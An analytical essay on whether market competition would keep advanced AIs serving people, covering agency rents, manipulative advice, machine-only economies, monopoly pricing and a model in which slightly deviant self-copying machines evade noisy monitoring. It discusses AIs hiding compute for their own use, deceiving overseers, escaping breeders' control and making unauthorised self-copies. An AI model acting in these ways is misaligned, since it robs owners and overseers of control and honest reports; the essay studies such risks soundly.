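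Suppose an owned AI and an independent AI each cost $5 an hour to run. The owner pays $5 for an hour's work. The independent AI might try to charge $20, but rivals would undercut any price above $5, so its customer also pays $5. This leaves the independent AI with no money to save for plans of its own.

This holds for work that a customer can specify and check, but it is less convincing for advice. An AI whose goal was to do what its owner wanted would say when an expensive medical scan was unnecessary, whereas one that sold scans would say so only if honesty brought in more business than it lost. The essay compares AIs to pet dogs, which are products that meet a demand and have also adapted to human company. But pug buyers wanted flat faces, which they could see, and the dogs bred to have them struggle to breathe.

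The claim also depends on humans owning all the capital. The author argues that if AIs owned most of it, voluntary trade would still leave people richer than they are now. Even if that is true, AIs would be the customers with the most to spend, so a competing AI would mainly serve other AIs.

### Work that customers cannot judge

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the difference between persuading someone and helping them. An AI that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no one can quickly measure whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Profit is also easy to measure, and he fears that firms pursuing it with powerful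 AI would eventually earn it mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. He also fears that investors who wanted to do some good would end up with advisers skilled at convincing them that they had done it.

Extortion and theft are illegal, but much manipulation is not, and competition may not reduce it. Airlines have a strong reason to be safe because crashes are widely reported. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, note that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. By contrast, someone who takes bad pension advice may not find out for thirty years, and even then may be unable to tell it from bad luck. If customers cannot recognise better advice, an adviser gains more by appearing competent than by improving the advice, and more competition strengthens that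 incentive.

Customers could hire a second AI to check the first. This would help most where the checker had a track record on questions whose answers later became known. Otherwise, customers would find the checker just as hard to judge. A superintelligence would also do more work that no human could evaluate, so the problem would spread from pensions and medicine to ordinary purchases.

History is more encouraging than Christiano's scenario. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that life has improved since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on more and more such measures and pursued them harder. But during that time, sellers were about as clever as their customers.

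### What an agent keeps for itself

In economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, and the principal is the person who hires the agent. The principal cannot fully see what the agent does, so the agent may gain something for itself, called an agency rent.

Suppose a client hires an AI firm to write a program. Careful work costs the firm $9,000 in computing time and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Careless work costs almost nothing and succeeds half the time. The client sees only whether the program runs, and so pays only if it does. Careful work is worthwhile for the firm only if the payment is at least $30,000, because the extra 30 percentage points of success are then worth $9,000. At that price, the firm collects $24,000 on average, spends $9,000 and keeps $15,000.

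Underbidding would not remove this rent, though the researcher Wei Dai suggested in an online discussion that competition might. A rival that offered to work for $20,000 would not win the contract, because the client could work out that the rival would earn an average of $10,000 by being careless and only $7,000 by being careful. A rival with savings could instead pay the client $15,000 up front for the contract, and bidding of that kind would return the whole rent to the client. Better information would also reduce the rent. If careless work succeeded only 20 percent of the time, a payment of $15,000 would be enough to make careful work worthwhile, and the rent would fall to $3,000.

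Hanson uses the research on agency to answer Christiano. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more, when results are noisier, when each agent is more unusual, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that cleverer agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet still predict modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that stupid ones would serve the child better. If AIs make people's activities twice as valuable, he expects both the benefits to people and the rents to roughly double.

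Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that this research hardly covers the case in dispute. After searching widely and consulting specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take, and courts enforce any contract. These models therefore can't be used to predict how rents would change as the gap in ability widened. Several items on Hanson's list might get worse with superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI could hide more and its copies might coordinate easily. But copying an AI is far cheaper than training a person, so each AI would have closer substitutes than a human worker does.

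Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it did not, because AIs could slowly gain influence from rents of ordinary size. Hanson and Christiano agree that when people own the AIs, the owners receive everything the AIs earn except the agency rent, so that rent is what could make an AI rich. The rent need not be money. An AI would collect a rent in computing time if it told its owner a job needed 100 hours of computing, finished in 80 and used the rest for its own purposes. The size of the rent also can't be used to predict what the agent will do with it. If an employee saves up for a gun and shoots the employer, economists do not count the death as an agency rent.

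### When a firm no longer needs investors

Investors can influence a firm most easily while it is asking them for money. A firm that spends $10 million a year on expansion and earns $3 million must raise another $7 million every year and explain its plans each time. Once it earns $12 million, it can pay for the same expansion itself. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but this takes no money out of the firm. They can replace the managers if they have enough votes. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes while owning a small minority of the shares.

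Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, sees large technology firms as forerunners of independent AIs. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), he observes that these firms absorb vast resources to maintain and improve themselves, and accumulate wealth, while their shareholders have very limited control. He reads the growth of corporate saving in the sector as a sign of agency rents. That is possible, but firms also save to avoid taxes, buy competitors or prepare for a bad year, and shareholders may approve of all three.

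Retained earnings free a firm from investors much more than from customers. A firm with $50 million in the bank that lost $5 million a year could ignore its customers for only ten years. It could ignore human customers permanently only if it had customers who weren't human.

### Machines as customers

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines two companies that could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted their products. One turns steel into mining robots and sells them for steel, while the other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for more robots.

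Alexander then gives a good reason to doubt it. The first companies had to sell to humans, and later companies sold to earlier ones, so every chain of demand should end with a person. Chains of ownership should end with people too, though he is less sure about those. Nobody would gain by paying for a loop that served no one, so it would have to arise by accident. But a very long chain might drift away from what people want if each company served the next one's wishes slightly imperfectly. If every link preserved 99 percent of what the customer wanted, only about 37 percent would remain after a hundred links.

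Alexander also considers a philanthropist who endows an automated charity for mathematical research. The charity's preferences would influence the economy only in proportion to its money, perhaps a tenth of one percent. The same applies to any AI that can own property. An AI that has savings and wants more computing power is a final customer, just like a person buying a car, so a chain of demand can end with it without any accident.

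There is some evidence that AI systems can trade with one another without being told to. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without economic instructions, they produced things, exchanged resources, temporarily supported one another and negotiated over access to opportunities. But the researchers created the scarcity and the need for energy, so the results do not show that an AI would come to want resources for itself.

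Korinek asks whether an economy could run entirely on such customers. He treats people and machines alike, as entities that use up goods to maintain themselves and supply work in return. His simplest example has a fixed amount of land or energy, T, and a single good. Output is

Y = T^α (AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)^(1−α),

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are the numbers of people and machines, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and α is the share of income that goes to landowners. Each population grows until its members get just enough to maintain themselves.

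To see how this works, let T be 1,000 and α be one half. Suppose a machine does the work of four people, and a person and a machine each need one unit of output to keep going. The economy can then settle in any of these positions:

| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| People own all the land | 1,333 | 667 | 2,000 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

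When people own the land, machines allow the population to be a third larger. A worker's wage covers a quarter of what a person needs, and rent from the land covers the rest. When machines own the land, output is twice as high, but no humans are alive to consume it. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. The technology is the same in the last two rows, so who owns the land determines whether people survive.

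Real populations do not keep growing until incomes fall to subsistence, and birth rates have generally fallen as incomes rose, so the human numbers are not a forecast. The machine numbers are more plausible, because whoever owns the machines has a reason to build more as long as each one earns more than its upkeep costs.

Korinek also finds that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero in the long run unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the income beyond what machines need for upkeep, the second is that the land and other scarce inputs people live on are worthless to machines, and the third is that human labour is essential to something machines cannot do without. Agency rents threaten the first condition because they let machines keep some of the income. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018),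 Korinek adds that machines could also start out with resources, or gain them by saving more patiently than people or by force.

Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) reports that human consumption accounted for 68 percent of American output in 2018 and investment for 18 percent. He counts the investment as resources that machines absorb, and thinks the true figure is much higher because firms record most such spending as a running cost. But people build most factories to consume what they produce, so the division shows how one would measure a machine economy without showing that one had begun.

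### How prices could fail to stop self-copying machines

Korinek shows that a machine-only economy could exist, but not how an economy in which people owned everything would become one. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a way this could happen even if no person or machine had that goal.

The model economy uses hardware, H, and electricity, E, to produce output F(H, E). Doubling both inputs doubles output, but the supply of electricity is fixed. Output can be consumer goods or new hardware, and hardware lasts one period, so people can consume only F(H, E) − H. A single machine with e units of electricity produces f(e) = F(1, e).

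For example, if output is F = 4HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E is 1,000 units of electricity, consumption is highest with 1,000 machines. Each machine uses one unit of electricity and makes two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. With 1,500 machines, output would rise from 2,000 to 2,400, but replacements would take 1,500, so consumption would fall from 1,000 to 900.

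In Ely and Szentes's model, each machine runs software with a parameter h. The machine devotes the first h units of its output to making new machines and the rest to consumer goods, and it installs a copy of its software on every machine it makes. People cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it. The best value of h is 1. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.5, which each make one and a half copies and only half a unit of consumer goods. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices would stop these machines from spreading.

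If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop deviant machines, those with a higher h, from copying themselves. Suppose people pay 1 for a standard machine and nothing for a deviant one, and a unit of electricity costs 1. The owner of a deviant machine would spend 1 on electricity and earn only 0.5 from consumer goods, because the copies are worthless. The owner therefore leaves it unplugged, and it makes no copies. The economy stays at the efficient outcome, as one would expect from the First Welfare Theorem.

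Even here, transparency is not quite enough to stop the deviant machine. If buyers paid 1 for every kind of machine, its owner could sell the extra half a machine for as much as the missing half unit of consumer goods would have earned. The owner would lose nothing by running it, and it would spread even though everyone could see it. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices would stop it, but they don't prove that the market must settle on those prices.

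If nobody can read the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. Every owner of a deviant machine is then in this position. The efficient outcome is unstable, because a single machine with h = 1.5 has about 58 descendants after ten generations.

### Why small deviations get through

In the most realistic, intermediate case, people see a noisy reading of how many machines a machine's parent made before they buy it. The reading equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. If a is 0.1, standard machines give readings between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers pay the normal price for anything in that range. A reading above 1.1 can come only from a deviant. Ely and Szentes assume the harshest response in that case, which is to scrap all the copies.

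An error reveals a machine with h = 1.01 only if it is above 0.09. Errors that large are rare if their probability falls towards the limit. The table uses a triangular distribution, in which errors are most likely near zero and their probability falls linearly to zero at ±0.1.

| Copies made (h) | Chance of exposure | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
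| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Large deviations die out, but small ones spread because the gain shrinks in proportion to the deviation while the penalty shrinks with its square. Economists would call the gain first-order and the penalty second-order. For a small enough deviation, the gain always exceeds the penalty. Cutting the deviation from 2 percent to 1 percent, for example, halves the extra copies but cuts the chance of exposure to a quarter.

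The general proof is short. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is below x, and let g be the density of the errors. A deviant leaves at least h·G(1 + a − h) surviving copies on average. The slope of this expression as h changes is

G(1 + a − h) − h·g(1 + a − h).

At h = 1, the first term is 1 because a standard machine never gives a reading above 1 + a, and the second is 0 because the density falls to zero at a. The slope is therefore 1, so a machine with h slightly above 1 leaves more than one surviving copy. This holds for any nonzero a, however small.

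In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines, and humans consume nothing. In the example, 3,000 machines share the 1,000 units of electricity, and each produces exactly one unit of output, its own replacement. No machine has output to spare for extra copies. If a machine set aside a little for people, it would leave less than one copy, and its line would die out.

This result does not show how fast the drift would happen. If a is 0.1 and buyers scrap every exposed copy, the most successful deviant in the triangular example would take about 140 generations to double in number. Making the readings ten times as precise would raise this to about 14,000 generations. Even if monitoring cannot stop the drift, it might delay it for longer than anyone needs to plan for, unless machine generations are very short.

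It also matters that errors become gradually rarer as they get larger, as they do in most real measurements. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 would be exposed 5 percent of the time, and only about 0.96 copies would survive. The penalty would then be first-order as well, and harsh enough treatment of exposed machines would keep deviants out.

It is also odd that people keep supplying electricity in the final outcome. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero, so owners of electricity would lose nothing by switching it off, and hungry people would have an excellent reason to do so. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that people always sell their electricity at the market price. Even without that assumption, halving the supply would only halve the number of machines. To get consumer goods again, people would need machines with the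 old software, which would be possible only if someone had kept a copy.

### Cowen's objections

In the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the work, saying that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested several changes, including dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Rising costs would limit the number of machines, as the fixed supply of electricity already does in the model. But a deviant needs only to reproduce slightly faster than the machines around it, so higher costs would remove its advantage only if they rose more steeply for the deviant than for the standard machine.

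Cowen also objected that people have too few options. As he understood the draft, they can only destroy a deviant they have detected, whereas economists know many subtler contracts for agents whose actions cannot be seen. If machines did not mind risk, a suitable contract should be available. The client in the software example used such a contract, paying only for a program that ran. The objection is strong if the machines respond to rewards, as a superintelligence presumably would. But the machines in the model have no goals and follow their code, so a bonus would not change what they do. It could change what their makers do, if the makers could control h and buyers could measure it well enough.

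Finally, he suggested that deviant machines might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. A machine that stole electricity from other machines, for example, would give their owners a reason to track it down. In the original model, the owners of deviants have no such reason.

### Breeders and blind selection

A more basic objection is that people choose which AIs to copy. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point against the view that market competition will breed selfish, power-hungry AIs. Natural selection often favours selfishness because nobody is directing it, but dog breeders have produced many gentle breeds by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. AI developers likewise decide which systems to train and release, and GPT-5 came from those decisions rather than from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

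Breeders also knew nothing of DNA, just as developers understand little of what happens inside a neural network, yet they got much of what they wanted. They sometimes failed, and some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AIs. They claim that selfishness will not arise by default as long as people control how AIs reproduce. They agree that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision.

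This matters for the Ely and Szentes model because its machines install their own software on their offspring. A developer could instead install a tested master copy on every new machine. A machine with h = 1.01 would still build slightly too many machines, but the new machines would not inherit the error, so the drift would never start. How well this works depends on who makes the master copy. Ely and Szentes regard using AI to train other AI as an early form of the replication they describe, and a flaw that enters through training would be in the master copy.

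Developers could also be stricter than a market. If they scrapped every machine with a reading above about 1.086, which is well inside the normal range, they would lose 1 percent of the standard machines, leaving 0.99 copies for each one made. They would also scrap nearly 3 percent of the copies of a machine with h = 1.01, leaving it with 0.98. The deviant's copies would then become less common relative to standard machines. Individual buyers would not be this strict, because almost every machine with such a reading is good.

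The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident in breeders. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open and control erodes. They worry that the first could turn into the second. Centuries of breeding did not make cattle harder to control, because giving more milk does not help a cow escape. But developers select AIs for intelligence, which would help an AI deceive them or escape. The three also argue, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that any imperfect control over reproduction favours AIs that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

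Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger is, and argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich had earlier argued that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness comes from, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. For evolution to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without any developer noticing and correcting it. The small deviations in the Ely and Szentes model nearly fit that description, and they require no deception because each is too small to distinguish from noise.

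Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. The experiments show that AIs could escape a breeder's control, but they do not show that selfish AIs are already outbreeding the rest.

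Competition affects how careful breeders can afford to be. A firm that scrapped 1 percent of its good machines would bear the whole cost, while a less careful rival could charge slightly less and let deviant machines into the general population. Customers might pay extra for the careful firm's machines, as they do for a safe airline, but a deviation of 1 percent is much harder to notice than a crash. Boudry and Friederich attribute the safety of modern aircraft to regulation and better engineering as well as to passengers' preferences. Machine makers might likewise need a law requiring all of them to scrap doubtful machines, so that none could undercut the others by keeping them.

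## How rivals limit prices and profits

The competition argument relies on the same undercutting that would drive a careful machine maker out of business. Suppose, as before, that an AI's work costs $5 an hour, now including the return that investors could earn elsewhere. If customers pay $8, new firms lease computers and offer the same service until the price falls to $5. Economists call this the zero-profit condition. The name is slightly misleading, because the firms still pay their suppliers and investors the going rate and lose only the extra $3, which economists call rent.

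Economists call a firm in this position a price taker. Like the wheat farmer, it would lose its customers if it charged a penny more than the market price.

Two sellers can be enough to push prices down to cost. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z*, a glossary, uses the example of Airbus and Boeing. If both charge the same price, either can win every order by charging slightly less, so they keep undercutting each other until the price equals the cost of making one more aircraft. This assumes that airlines see no difference between the aircraft, that either company could supply the whole market, and that the two do not collude. Buyers must also notice the lower price. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that AI shoppers could intensify price competition because they can search more easily than people.

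All of this also assumes that rivals can do the work as cheaply as the firm they are undercutting, but a superintelligence might have no such rival.

### When one seller is far better

Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units at a price of P, so they would buy 90 units at a price of 10 and none at 100. An AI firm can produce each unit for 1, and its only rival can produce the same thing for 10. The rival loses money at any price below 10, so the AI firm charges just under 10 and makes all the sales. It sells about 90 units and earns about 9 on each, for a profit of about 810.

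If the rival then cuts its unit cost to 2, the leader has to charge just under 2. It sells about 98 units at a profit of about 1 each, for a total profit of about 98. The leader is as efficient as before, but it has lost seven-eighths of its profit because its rival improved.

With no rival, the leader would charge 50.50, the price that maximises (P − 1)(100 − P). A rival whose unit cost is above 50.50 does not change the leader's price or profit.

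| Rival's unit cost | Leader's price | Units sold | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 2,030 |
| 60 | 50.50 | 49.5 | 2,450 |

The second-best seller's cost caps the price the leader can charge, so the leader's profit depends on the gap between their costs. The number of rivals hardly matters, since a hundred firms with a unit cost of 10 would leave the leader with the same profit of 810 as one such firm would.

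When the cap disappears, customers pay more and get less. At a price of 50.50, the leader sells only half of what it would sell at cost. In a model of AI and the labour market, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) likewise finds that a monopolist produces less than competing AI firms would, though it hires different kinds of workers in the same proportions.

In the 810 result, the rival has no obvious reason to offer a price as low as 10, because it sells nothing and would earn nothing at that price even if customers came. *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, a post about work by the economists Myatt and Ronayne, describes this as a theoretical challenge to the textbook account. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, shows that the outcome survives it. The rival can pick its price at random from a narrow range just above 10, and the leader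 still charges 10, because charging slightly more would gain it too little to justify the risk of losing every customer. Kartik also proves, under mild assumptions, that 10 is the only price the market can settle on as long as neither firm uses a strategy when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better.

*The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition* (2009) reports laboratory experiments on three versions of this market, each with a different gap between the two firms' costs. The narrower the gap, the further the average price rose above the theory's prediction. The fall from 810 to 98 may therefore overstate how much a close rival helps customers, at least when people set the prices.

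A superintelligence might also be better than its rivals rather than cheaper. Suppose two AIs can each draft a patent application for $1, and a client values the leader's draft at $100 and the rival's at $60. The rival would cut its price to as little as $1, which would leave the client $59 better off. The leader can charge up to $41 and still match that offer. Its profit on each draft again equals its lead, here $40 of extra quality. But if no rival can do a task, such as designing a drug for a disease that no one else has been able to treat, the client's only alternative is to go without, so competition doesn't limit the price. A superintelligence well ahead of all others would presumably do a lot of such work.

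### Who pays for the training run

This section has so far assumed that every unit costs the same to produce. For AI developers, training a model is expensive but running another copy is cheap. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI-intensive industries naturally tend towards concentration because a large firm can spread the cost of training over more customers.

Now suppose, in the same example, that training a model costs 500 and each unit of work then costs 1. Two firms with equally good models would undercut each other until the price reached 1, which would cover their running costs but none of their training costs, so each would lose 500. A firm that foresees this won't train the second model. The first firm then has the market to itself, charges 50.50 and makes 1,950 after paying for training. Intense price competition between equally good models can therefore lead to monopoly,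 because the prospect of it deters a second firm from entering.

Competition is milder if firms have to commit to a capacity before they set prices, much as AI developers do when they order data centres. Economists usually analyse this case with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. With three firms, each would earn about 613 before paying for training. A fourth would bring that down to 392, too little to cover training, so the market has room for three. The price then settles at about 26, which is roughly half the monopoly price but still 26 times the cost of producing another unit.

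In 1982, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even a single seller might have to keep its price low. If other firms can enter and leave a market without loss, a newcomer can undercut an incumbent that earns excess profit, take that profit and leave before the incumbent responds. They called such a market contestable. In the example, the incumbent could charge no more than 6.34, the price at which it sells about 94 units and just recovers the 500 it spent on training. Customers would then get most of the benefit of competition even if no competitor entered.

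The theory requires that a newcomer can get its money back when it leaves the market. Economists found that air fares depended more on the airlines already flying a route than on those that might start, even though airlines seemed to fit the theory because they can move planes between routes. Training a model fits much worse. A developer that gives up can rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on electricity and computing time, and few people will pay much for its model just after it has lost a price war.

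The markets in which firms use AI are much easier to enter. To show how far AI lets a firm grow, *AI and the Economy* mentions Medvi, an American telehealth start-up that was reportedly on track for $1.8 billion in annual revenue with two employees. The example also suggests that a newcomer needs little if it can rent the AI. The market for AI itself becomes easy to enter when developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because somebody else has already paid for the training.

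The threat of new rivals entering a superintelligence's market depends on whether they can rent or download a comparable model. If the incumbent owned the only such model, it could refuse to supply challengers or charge them a fee that took most of their profit.

### The AI industry in 2026

Today's AI industry shows strong signs of rivalry. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. They found that the number of models and suppliers was growing rapidly, that open-source entrants drove much of this growth, and that the leading models changed often. No single model dominated every use. In the 2026 version, they report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

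A leading seller can be very profitable even when AI is cheap, because costs have fallen along with prices. When every seller's costs fall, the effect on the leader's profit depends on how customers respond. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price cut raises short-run use by slightly more than 10 percent, so customers' total spending hardly changes. Suppose it does not change at all and one seller's running costs are a tenth of its closest rival's. If that seller sets its price at the rival's cost, it keeps 90 percent of its revenue after running costs, whether the price is a dollar or a tenth of a cent.

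Customers also often pay more for a closed model when an equally intelligent open-source one is available. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones that were equally intelligent by their measure. Yet open models' share of tokens, the chunks of text suppliers use to measure usage, stayed below 30 percent, according to a passage of the study that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Customers may be paying for reliability, speed or security, or they may not have switched yet. Either way, sellers of closed models can charge far more than a close substitute costs without losing most of their business, which suggests that they have some market power.

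Switching costs could also shield a superintelligence from rivals. Most firms in the data concentrate their use on one model, although more of them try several than before. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that licenses its model to a company, which adapts it for users and can later switch to an entrant's model. The developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer if the company can apply what it has learned to the new model. Developers therefore have a reason to make that experience hard to transfer, and a superintelligence that had run a client's business for years might be very hard to replace.

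Economists disagree about how competitive this market will be. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that the market might tip, with one firm's advantage reinforcing itself until the others could not catch up. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market more like the electricity grid, with many suppliers, prices close to cost, and most of the value going to users. It points out that OpenAI, which had kept its best models closed, released capable open-weight models in August 2025.

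The two predictions may apply to different products. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so last year's abilities can become a cheap commodity while the newest remain scarce. A superintelligence that had outpaced its rivals would, by definition, be selling scarce abilities. Leading developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap between public models could understate the gap between firms.

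### Does AI research lengthen a lead?

Hanson expects close rivals because most innovation has come in small steps. The main reason to doubt him is that AI can now help to improve AI. The developer with the best model also has the best help with research, so it might build each new model sooner than its rivals until none of them can catch up.

Using AI to speed up research may not lengthen a developer's lead. Suppose a leader and a follower take the same path, with the follower six months behind. AI speeds up the leader's research, but the follower gets the same help six months later, when it has an equally good model. The follower is still six months behind, though more progress now happens in six months.

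If the cost of a given piece of work falls tenfold every year, a follower six months behind has about 3.16 times the leader's unit cost. In the earlier example, where the leader's cost is 1, the leader's profit is then about 209. If both firms progress twice as fast, the same six-month gap means a tenfold difference in cost, and the profit rises to 810. At four times the original pace, the follower's cost is 100, and the leader can charge the full monopoly price. Faster progress by both firms can therefore remove the cap on prices even if the follower stays six months behind.

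Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. This roughly coincided with new training methods and probably owed little to AI doing research.

Developers' measurements from 2026 show AI taking on much more of the work of AI research. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities, and the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.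 By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, partly because they still have to wait for computing time to run experiments. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some METR colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI would have to speed up research labour about fivefold to double overall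 progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied that a far larger speed-up would be needed.

Sudden jumps in AI capability are hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gained about eight points on a capability index in two months, according to a rough reading of a chart in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists several possible causes besides AI doing research, including chance, Anthropic catching up after a slow period, and an unusually large training run. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend.

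The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

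It is much less clear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. On the index METR used, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. But both of METR's explanations for the difference are about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

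Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that competitors could use what Anthropic knows, and that its position depends partly on keeping secrets. Ideas that leak through departing staff, publications or the models themselves would help followers catch up sooner. This supports Hanson's view that a large lead would be hard to keep secret.

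The leader's profits can help it stay ahead. OpenAI says that computing power limits research and may become a more important limit as AI removes others, and computing power can be bought. In the cost example, the leader earns 810 and can spend it on the next model, while the follower, whose presence keeps the price down to 10, earns nothing. The follower has to pay for its research with money from investors who expect it to overtake the leader, from a government that wants a second supplier, or from some other business. If that money runs out and the follower closes, the price rises from 10 to 50.50.

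A long lead in intelligence would also help less in some markets than in others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even a self-improving AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. A rival could start a similar trial a few months later and finish only a few months behind. Software and financial trading have no such delay, so a leader could turn better research into sales much sooner.

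### A monopoly won by a better product

American antitrust law would not necessarily restrain a leader without close rivals, because it does not forbid a firm from becoming the only seller. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a firm is guilty of monopolisation only if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it. The Court distinguished this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost because it had built up 87 percent of the market for centrally monitored alarm services by buying competitors and making restrictive agreements, rather than by offering much better alarms, which would have been lawful.

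American antitrust law also does not limit what a lawful monopolist may charge. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, attracts business acumen and encourages firms to take risks. The leader in the cost example could therefore legally charge 10 while its rival stayed in the market and 50.50 after it left.

European Union law also permits a firm to be dominant, but it is stricter about how a dominant firm behaves. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position and gives unfair prices as one example. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice asked whether the gap between cost and price was excessive and, if so, whether the price was unfair in itself or compared with competing products. Such cases are rare, though in 2021 the drug maker Aspen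 agreed to cut its European prices for six cancer medicines by an average of 73 percent. The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes duties on the largest online platforms without requiring proof of abuse.

A European regulator would probably want to challenge a price of 50.50 for something that costs 1 to produce, but it would first have to decide how much of the cost of training, including failed attempts, to count. If only the AI could do the work, the regulator would have no competing product for comparison. It might also need the AI's help to understand the AI's costs.

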